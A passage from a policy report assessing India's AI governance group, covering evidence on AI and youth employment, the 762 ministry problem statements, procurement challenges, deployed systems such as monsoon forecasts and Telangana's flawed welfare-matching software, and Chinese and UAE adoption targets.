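Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable. This version came out in November 2025, more than two months before the Survey.

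The gap has since grown. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated the study in August with data to June 2026 from ADP, a payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and risen by about 10% in the others. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. (The 16% figure comes from a different calculation, so it isn't directly comparable.)

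Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace human tasks, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help them work. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall.

It is not certain that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that some of the gap opened before ChatGPT, that it shrinks when they control for education, and that it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. But it kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, and it remained when they excluded technology firms. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

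On this evidence, AIGEG can't judge labour adjustment from total employment alone, because a steady total can hide a sharp fall in opportunities for young people. It also can't rely on counting lay-offs, which would miss people whom firms never hired. This matters more in India because the country needs millions of extra jobs every year for people entering the workforce.

### Call centres, IT services and Indian hiring

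Call centres are the clearest case of an exposed industry that has started to shrink. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

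A fall of 5.3% in nearly three years is serious but much slower than exposure scores alone might suggest. Pay also fell, so AIGEG would need to track earnings as well as jobs.

The global figure may not describe India. An American bank might replace its own call centre with AI, or give its Indian contractor more work because AI has made the contractor's staff more productive. The World Bank reports that jobs outsourced to developing countries through one large freelance platform fell by 39% in 2025. But it also cites some studies that found AI could increase outsourcing and others that found no measurable effect.

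Evidence from Indian IT companies is mixed too. Tata Consultancy Services, the largest, had about 613,000 employees in June 2025 and about 582,000 that December. When it announced lay-offs in July, its chief executive attributed them to mismatched skills, not productivity gains from AI. According to NASSCOM, the industry as a whole added about 126,000 jobs in the year to March 2025, taking its workforce to 5.8 million. These figures are too old to show the effects of the AI systems released in 2026.

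Job advertisements give an earlier warning. The World Bank reports that generative AI has reduced monthly listings in South Asia by about 20% in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace. In India, entry-level workers were hit hardest, much as in the United States. The average effect across firms in South Asia was far smaller, and firms with strong international links cut job listings more than local firms did.

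A 20% fall in job advertisements can mean a much smaller fall in employment. If a firm with 1,000 workers normally hires 100 people a year and now hires 80, its workforce is only 2% smaller after a year than it would have been. Employers may also use AI to write advertisements for jobs they have little intention of filling. AIGEG could use advertisements as an early signal, then check payroll records to see whether hiring fell.

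### Informal work and slow statistics

Informal workers are hard to include in any of these forecasts. The World Bank estimates that nearly 90% of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries work in businesses with fewer than ten people, and that more than half are self-employed. Yet its survey on AI adoption covered only formal firms with at least five employees, including 1,355 in India. Few of these firms expected AI to reduce their own workforce. Even if that proves correct, a growing firm could take customers from small businesses the survey left out.

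Informal workers can also lose income even when AI does none of their work. A laid-off call-centre agent may dismiss her cook and stop buying lunch from the stall outside her office. The cook and the stallholder have exposure scores close to zero. To estimate such losses, officials would need to know how office workers spend their pay and how many people in the area depend on that spending.

Official statistics are improving but still too coarse for the labour test. India has published employment figures every month since May 2025, but the monthly bulletins mainly cover broad measures such as the unemployment rate. The detailed occupational data that forecasters need take longer to appear.

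Small samples are an even bigger problem. Suppose the survey reaches 5,000 workers in one state and 4% of them, or 200, have highly exposed jobs. If AI eliminated 5% of those jobs, the survey would find ten fewer workers in them. But the number could easily differ by 20 from one survey to the next by chance. Officials could combine several months of data, but they would learn of the losses later.

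Private researchers may fill some of the gaps. In September 2026 the Institute for Human Flourishing, a new India-based research lab, announced an AI and Jobs Observatory to track workers' experiences, according to Business Standard's *India-based research policy lab launched at UNGA to promote pro-worker AI* (2026). S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's secretary, welcomed its plans to gather evidence, particularly on the informal economy. The observatory could be very useful if it follows the same workers over several years, because a single round of interviews can't show whether someone's pay recovered.

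### How quickly a forecast goes out of date

AI can improve faster than officials collect statistics. Between 2023 and 2024, AI's score on one set of software engineering problems rose from 4.4% to 71.7%. A forecast based on AI's programming ability at the start of that period would have been far too low by the end. The ILO's current scores for tasks' exposure to AI date from 2025, so some may already be too low.

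The World Bank's projections depend heavily on how quickly it assumes occupations will become exposed to AI. In its moderate scenario, 2.5% of the remaining unexposed occupations become exposed each year, and about a quarter of employment in low- and middle-income countries is exposed by 2035. At 10% a year, which might happen if robots improved quickly, the share exceeds half. The World Bank considers the moderate scenario the most likely, but AI's recent progress is a good reason to plan for the faster one too.

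The speed of adoption is even less certain. In the World Bank's scenarios, the share of people in these countries who use AI rises more than tenfold in a decade, or nearly twentyfold if they are on course to catch up with rich countries by 2055. A ten-year roadmap with a single predicted number of lost jobs would therefore be misleading. AIGEG should publish a range, state its assumptions about AI progress and adoption, and revise the range and assumptions at least once a year.

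### What a revised forecast could support

A weak forecast can justify a cheap precaution even when it can't justify an expensive one. In a hypothetical example, an official thinks AI may displace some call-centre workers, and each displaced worker would lose ₹100,000 in pay. Reserving a training place would cost ₹10,000 per worker and prevent the loss, so it would be worthwhile if the chance of displacement were above 10%. Delaying the software would also prevent the loss but forgo ₹60,000 in savings per worker, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 60%.

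Current forecasts can help plan training, choose which cities to monitor and decide which workers need income support, but they are rarely good enough to justify deferring a particular AI use for years. Exposure scores apply to whole occupations, so they can't distinguish the effect of automated agents from the effect of software that drafts replies for human agents to check.

Regular revision would help most if AIGEG also tested its earlier predictions. It could forecast how many people under 25 will get formal jobs in business services in each large city, then compare the forecast with payroll data from the Employees' Provident Fund Organisation, which manages retirement savings for formal workers. The organisation publishes this data monthly by age and industry. The data leaves out informal workers and doesn't show occupations, but it would reveal a sharp fall in hiring sooner than most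 surveys.

AIGEG could also set a trigger for reviewing a label. For instance, it might reconsider the labour score for automated agents if hiring of young people in a call-centre city fell 15% behind hiring in similar cities for six months. Comparing cities would help to rule out a national recession as the cause, but not a local problem such as the closure of a large employer.

Employers' own plans would be better evidence than exposure scores. If three companies in one city told officials that they intended to automate 8,000 jobs each within a year, AIGEG would know roughly how many people were at risk, where they lived and when they would need work. It could then reasonably argue for a short deferral with an end date, while the city arranged training and income support. Companies have little reason to volunteer such plans, so the government would probably need to require large employers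 to disclose them in advance.

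## The ten-year roadmap and the projects under way

AIGEG is supposed to put its job forecasts into a roadmap for using AI over the next decade. MeitY specified no other contents for the roadmap.

The order doesn't require the roadmap to name AI uses, set dates or include a budget. It lists the roadmap and the classification as separate duties, so AIGEG could finish the roadmap without using the labels. That would be a waste, because both need much of the same information. A roadmap entry for automated call-centre agents, for example, could give the number of workers at risk in each city, the current label, and the date when AIGEG will review it.

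### The Survey's three phases

The Economic Survey 2025-26 ends with its own phased roadmap, under which India should "build coordination first, capacity next, and binding policy leverage last". The table summarises the three phases.

| Phase | When it starts | Main policies |
|---|---|---|
| First | Straight away | Get the announced institutions working; share code, public datasets and computing power; write data rules under the data protection act; expand "earn-and-learn" placements |
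| Medium term | Once coordination works and early experiments have produced evidence | Scale up selectively; write duties for AI firms into law, graduated by scale and sector; have the AI Safety Institute test systems against dangerous scenarios |
| Long term | Not stated | Secure advanced computing hardware through partnerships and diplomacy; adapt schools, training and the labour market |

These phases set the order of government policies but don't schedule particular uses of AI. During the first phase, AIGEG could label Hindi farm advice "deploy" and call-centre agents "defer", and neither label would have to change when the second phase began. A start-up couldn't use the Survey's roadmap to find out when it could sell X-ray software to public clinics.

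The phases have no dates either. The second starts when certain conditions hold. This is sensible, because a fixed date could arrive before anyone had learned from the experiments. But the Survey doesn't say how much evidence is enough or who decides that coordination works, so officials could stay in the first phase indefinitely or declare it finished whenever they liked.

The Survey's detailed paragraphs put graduated duties in the medium term, alongside scaling. Its opening slogan, however, suggests that binding rules would come in a third stage, after selective scaling, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Economic Survey Urges Reality Check on India's AI Strategy* describes the sequence that way. The chapter's conclusion goes further than the detailed paragraphs and warns that questions of accountability and safety "cannot be deferred" as AI spreads into critical sectors.

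Although the plan is meant to protect workers, it leaves labour adaptation until last, probably because adaptation takes longest. A child who started school at six in 2026 would turn 16 in 2036, when the ten-year roadmap ends. A better primary curriculum would do almost nothing for the workforce within that period, and the government would have to start on it now for it to help even by the end. The Survey does put the earn-and-learn scheme, which could help older pupils much sooner, in the first phase.

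India is still mostly in the first phase. Shared computing is the most advanced part. By August, the government had approved about 9.3 million hours of subsidised processor time for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). It had also approved 58 AI centres of excellence, of which 22 had been started. A further 543 data and AI labs will teach data annotation, data curation and applied data science at vocational colleges, according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). These labs should produce people who can help build AI systems, but they don't train nurses, clerks and farm advisers to tell when a system is wrong, which matters at least as much for the skills test.

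In other respects the government isn't following the Survey's order. Although the first phase has produced little published evidence, the IT ministry is preparing a paper on an AI law, which Hindustan Times reports is late. In February PIB, the government's press office, described India's approach as an "AI diffusion" strategy of using AI across sectors at population scale, whereas the Survey recommends experimenting first and scaling selectively.

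### What AIGEG has produced

As of 6 December 2026, nearly eight months after the order, there was no public sign of a draft roadmap or a classification of any AI use, and no public record of a meeting of AIGEG or TPEC.

The group may have met in private, since the order doesn't require it to announce meetings or publish minutes. By the end of April, an official familiar with its discussions had described its plans to Aryan, so some work had probably begun. TPEC could start work as soon as the ministry created it, but Tech Observer noted in the spring that it had not yet announced its first meetings or priorities. In July the government told Parliament only that it had "initiated" AIGEG, TPEC and the AI Safety Institute.

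Eight months is not very long for a new committee to write a ten-year plan. It matters more that ministries are choosing and installing AI systems in the meantime. The longer AIGEG waits, the more of its labels will apply to systems already in use, and officials will find it harder to withdraw a system than to delay one.

### The list of 762 problems

The largest of these efforts began at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi told ministries to look for AI applications in their own fields. The Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates the central ministries, then collected 762 "problem statements" from 62 ministries and departments and passed them to the IT ministry. Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation* describes the process, reproducing a government statement from July.

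A problem statement describes something a ministry would like to fix. It becomes a use case only when somebody proposes a particular system for a particular setting. ANI blurred this distinction by reporting that the IndiaAI Mission had identified 762 "use cases". A problem such as "Farmers wait too long for crop insurance" could lead to software that reads satellite images, a chatbot that explains the forms, or a decision to hire more clerks. The software and the chatbot would get different readiness scores, and hiring clerks wouldn't require any.

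The July statement mentions no test of readiness for the 762 entries. The closest thing to one was a workshop in April 2024 that helped central and state officials assess their data and identify possible uses. That covers part of the data test, but the workshop took place almost two years before the list existed. The government did list some safeguards for its AI systems, including the data protection act and 13 research projects on topics such as bias and auditing. These deal mainly with harm, and the research projects are meant to produce tools, not to approve particular systems.

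The IT ministry has set no date for choosing projects from the list, EconoTimes' *India Identifies 762 Government Problem Statements for Potential AI Solutions* (2026) reports. IndiaAI programmes had produced 62 prototypes and put 20 systems into use in public institutions as of August, according to an official factsheet cited in the same article. Jitin Prasada gave Parliament the same two figures that month and attributed them to 11 national hackathons and challenges.

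The factsheet didn't match the 20 systems to the 762 problems, and several of the challenges were under way before the list existed, so the government can't be said to have dealt with 3% of the list (20 out of 762). The match between the 62 prototypes and the 62 ministries and departments is a coincidence. The figure of 20 also doesn't show how many people use the systems or whether they work.

The list would still be a good place for AIGEG to start. Rating all 762 entries on four tests would require 3,048 scores. If each entry took one team a week, ten teams would finish in about 76 weeks. AIGEG could save much of that time by first setting aside problems that don't need AI, then grouping similar entries, such as requests for help translating or summarising files.

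### The eleven challenges

In the meantime, public bodies are using competitions to select some of the AI systems. In a typical challenge, a public body describes a task, teams propose systems, judges make a shortlist, and the best teams get a pilot or a contract. The table shows five of the 11 challenges as they stood in the July statement. The last column adds a question a readiness assessor would need to ask.

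| Task | Stage in July 2026 | Readiness question |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting cybercrime complaints | Connected to the national cybercrime centre's systems | Do staff notice misfiled complaints? |
| Matching photos of exam candidates | Deployment begun | Can a wrongly flagged candidate get a quick hearing? |
| Extracting information from multilingual documents | Deployment under way | How accurate is it in each language? |
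| Cancer screening and diagnosis | Ethical review before use | Can clinic staff catch missed cancers? |
| Deciding public health insurance claims | Prototypes and pilots | What happens to the people who assess claims now? |

The judges compare teams with one another, whereas a readiness test determines whether even the best team's system is suitable for India yet. The ethical review provides a check on the cancer systems, but it deals mostly with harm to patients.

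The first challenge covered healthcare, farming, governance, learning disabilities and climate change, and officials shortlisted 30 systems for pilots. They chose five teams, one for each field, for national deployment while pilots were still running in several states. Under the three-way sort, a system would normally finish its pilot before moving to "deploy". Choosing the winners early saves time but gives officials a reason to overlook bad pilot results.

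The exam system shows how a use can look ready and still cause trouble. The Union Public Service Commission, which recruits senior civil servants, is using face recognition to find people who register twice or sit the exam for somebody else. It has plenty of photographs, and the software displaces few workers. But to find duplicates among a million candidates, the software has to compare every photo with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. Even if it wrongly matched only one pair in a billion, it would flag about 500 pairs of innocent people. (Checking each candidate only against his or her own earlier photo would take a million comparisons.)

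Staff could check 500 pairs by hand in a few days, so the system could be reasonably safe if they did so before accusing anyone. A careful skills or law test would require that check. The Survey would arguably have gone further, since it lists facial recognition among the uses to restrict.

The insurance project is the most relevant to the argument about jobs. It concerns claims under PM-JAY, a government scheme that pays for poorer families' hospital treatment. If software takes over most decisions, the people who now assess claims may need other work. The July statement doesn't mention their jobs. The government runs the scheme, so it could label the project "defer" or "pilot" without a new law.

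### The funding plan

The officials' April plan was to fund a few uses in healthcare, farming and education, with results within 12 to 18 months. It also included consultations to identify the jobs that AI would affect, and made retraining a priority.

The competitions go well beyond those three fields, including mineral exploration, financial reporting and civil service exams. Most probably reflect earlier decisions, so they don't prove officials have abandoned the plan. The latest round fits the plan well. The IndiaAI Mission and the National Cancer Grid, a network of cancer hospitals, have offered teams up to ₹5 million each for pilots in cancer care, according to Webindia123's *IndiaAI Mission invites proposals for AI-based cancer care solutions, offers pilot grants* (2026).

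At that price, a pilot for every one of the 762 problems would cost about ₹3.8 billion, less than 4% of the mission's budget, so a lack of money for pilots is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Wide deployment would cost far more, as would the staff needed to judge hundreds of pilots properly.

The 18-month deadline is a bigger problem. Counting from late April 2026, it falls in late October 2027. Farmers sow the main monsoon crop around June and July and harvest much of it between September and November. A farm pilot that missed the 2026 sowing season would have only the 2027 season left, and some of its harvest data would arrive after the deadline. Officials in a hurry would be tempted to report downloads or messages sent instead of harvest results. Cancer screening has a similar problem because a pilot can count the tumours it finds within a year, but it takes much more time to learn whether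 patients live longer.

### Monsoon forecasts for farmers

One of India's most promising uses of AI reached farmers before AIGEG existed. In the summer of 2025, the agriculture ministry sent text messages in five languages to about 38.9 million farmers in 13 states, forecasting when the monsoon would reach their area. The forecasts gave probabilities up to four weeks ahead and combined two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and the AIFS model from Europe's main weather forecasting centre, with 125 years of Indian rainfall records.

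Farmers need to know whether the first rains will last. If they sow and the rain then stops, the seedlings may die, forcing them to buy seed again. In 2025 the monsoon arrived early and then stalled for about three weeks, and the forecasts predicted the stall.

A probability is more useful here than a yes or no, because the same message can rightly lead two farmers to different decisions. Suppose a farmer would gain ₹3,000 by sowing early if the rains continue, and lose ₹7,000 if they stop. Sowing early is worthwhile only if the chance of continued rain is above 70%. For a neighbour with cheaper seed, who would gain the same but lose only ₹3,000, the threshold is 50%.

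In telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions because of the AI forecasts. This is encouraging evidence that farmers trusted the messages, but it doesn't show that they earned more, and the surveys had no comparison group. Stronger evidence comes from an earlier experiment in 250 villages in Telangana, where researchers randomly chose which villages got a monsoon forecast from an older kind of model. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they expected planted less land, and those whose forecast was better than they expected spent more on their crops. The AI forecasts still need a trial of their own.

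The project would have done well on all four readiness tests. Researchers could check the models against past monsoons, farmers needed no new equipment, the legal questions were minor, and the forecasts displaced almost no one. The tests would have given the right answer here and taken little time.

However, none of the four tests accounts for how many people a single error could reach. When farmers guess for themselves, some sow too early and others too late, so their mistakes partly cancel out. If one forecast is badly wrong, millions of farmers may make the same mistake in the same week. The ministry could reduce this risk by starting with regions where the models had the best record, and by telling farmers plainly how often past forecasts had failed.

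### Elephants and complaints

The official numbers for two other systems already in use give little information about results. Indian Railways has installed sensors on part of the Northeast Frontier Railway to stop trains from hitting elephants. A laser sends pulses of light along an optical fibre beside the track. An elephant's footsteps shake the ground and slightly change the light that comes back, and software tries to distinguish these vibrations from those of people, vehicles and trains. When it detects an elephant, it warns railway staff so that drivers can slow down.

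The system covered 141 kilometres of route by February 2026, and the railways had awarded contracts for another 981, according to EconoTimes. Those figures don't show how well it works. To judge the expansion, officials would want to know how many elephant crossings the system missed and how many false alarms it raised, since drivers who repeatedly brake for nothing may start to ignore the warnings. The data test should require the number of missed crossings, and the skills test should cover how drivers respond after repeated false alarms. Otherwise the use looks like an easy "deploy", because it replaces no workers and its mistakes leave the railway no worse off, as long as drivers stay as watchful as before.

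The second system is Samadhan Didi, a voice chatbot that the government introduced on 30 May 2026 to send citizens' complaints to the right department. According to the launch announcement, it can talk to people in all 22 languages listed in the constitution. That claim is ambitious because the list includes Maithili, and even the best speech system that Bhogale and colleagues tested got about a quarter of Maithili words wrong. A readiness assessor would want an error rate for each language. But a complaint sent to the wrong office does limited harm if someone there forwards it, and the chatbot could reduce such mistakes by reading back its choice of department before filing the complaint. A cautious "deploy" would make sense for the languages it recognises more accurately, and "pilot" for the rest.

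### Cancelled food cards in Telangana

Samagra Vedika, a system run by the state of Telangana, did much more damage. It links records from about 30 government databases to build a profile of each household, including any car, property or business its members own. Officials used it to find people who were too well off to qualify for welfare. Because the databases often lack a shared identity number, the software uses machine learning to predict whether records with similar names and addresses belong to the same person.

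These guesses can be wrong. Al Jazeera reported in January 2024 that a poor family in Hyderabad was refused subsidised food because records showed that the husband, Syed Ali, owned a car. He was a rickshaw puller, and the car apparently belonged to another man, Syed Hyder Ali.

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019, many without notice, though the software wasn't responsible for all of them. In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the cancelled cards through field visits. By that July, officials had processed 205,734 requests for review and found 15,471 households eligible, or 7.5%. If the same share of all the cancellations were wrong, about 140,000 households would have lost food they were entitled to. The true number could be higher or lower, because the families who asked for a review weren't a random sample and some families'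 circumstances had changed.

Whether the readiness tests would have caught this depends on how strictly officials applied them:

- On data, Telangana would have looked very strong to anyone who counted databases. An assessor would have found the problem only by measuring how often the software confused two people, particularly people with common names.
- On skills, the state had staff who could visit homes. The test would have had to check whether they overruled the software when it was wrong. Al Jazeera reported that officials tended to trust the software over what people told them.
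- On law, a narrow test would have asked only whether the state could check who was eligible. A broader one would have failed the system because families could lose food without a warning or a hearing.
- On labour adjustment, the system would have passed easily, since it displaced few workers.

A small pilot would have been the surest way to find the errors. If officials had visited 1,000 households flagged by the software before cancelling any cards, an error rate of 7.5% would have meant finding about 75 mistakes, and they could have estimated the true rate to within about 1.6 percentage points. The visits would have taken a few weeks and very little money, and the errors instead led to years of lost food and a Supreme Court case.

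An EU-style assessment would have been a more useful starting point, because the EU lists software that decides who gets essential benefits as high-risk, regardless of the state's data. But classifying the software as high-risk wouldn't have been enough to find the mistaken matches either, because someone would still have had to visit the households.

### Adoption targets in China and the UAE

China and the United Arab Emirates have simpler plans, each with a numerical target and a deadline. In August 2025 China's State Council, its cabinet, published guidelines for an "AI Plus" programme covering six fields, including science, industry and public services. The council aims for new AI devices and agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that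 the UAE plans to run 50% of its government on agents within two years.

| | Quantity | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | More than 70%, then more than 90% | 2027 and 2030 | Assess risks to employment |
| UAE | 50% of government | Within two years | None in the target itself |
| India's order | None | "The next decade" | Four readiness tests for each use |

When a target has a date, everybody can see if the government misses it. The ministry never gave AIGEG a deadline, so nobody can tell whether it is late. Officials with a target also have a reason to clear obstacles that a committee might otherwise discuss for years, such as old computer systems that can't share data.

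Both numbers are ambiguous. The State Council didn't define the penetration rate, so it could mean the share of firms that have bought an AI tool or the share of people who use one every day. Half of a government could mean half of its services, its transactions or its staff's work. If one service out of 100 handled 60% of all transactions, a government could meet a transaction target by automating only that service, or a service target by automating 50 others that few people use.

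Adoption targets also reward officials for deploying systems that aren't ready. Suppose an official has to automate 50 services, but only 35 have good data and trained staff. The other 15 count just as much towards the target, and their failures may not appear until later. Telangana's system would have counted towards such a target.

The same Chinese guidelines also call for officials to assess the employment risks of AI applications and steer innovation towards those likely to create work. AIGEG has a similar duty, which suggests that a government can combine deadlines with some attention to workers. But local officials can measure adoption much more easily than job losses, so they will probably put more effort into adoption.

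India could set deadlines for sorting AI uses rather than for adopting them. For example, AIGEG might promise to publish labels and scores for 100 of the 762 problems by the end of 2027, starting with systems already in use and those that can cut off someone's food, money or medical care. Such a promise would be easy to check, and AIGEG would gain nothing by labelling a bad system "deploy".
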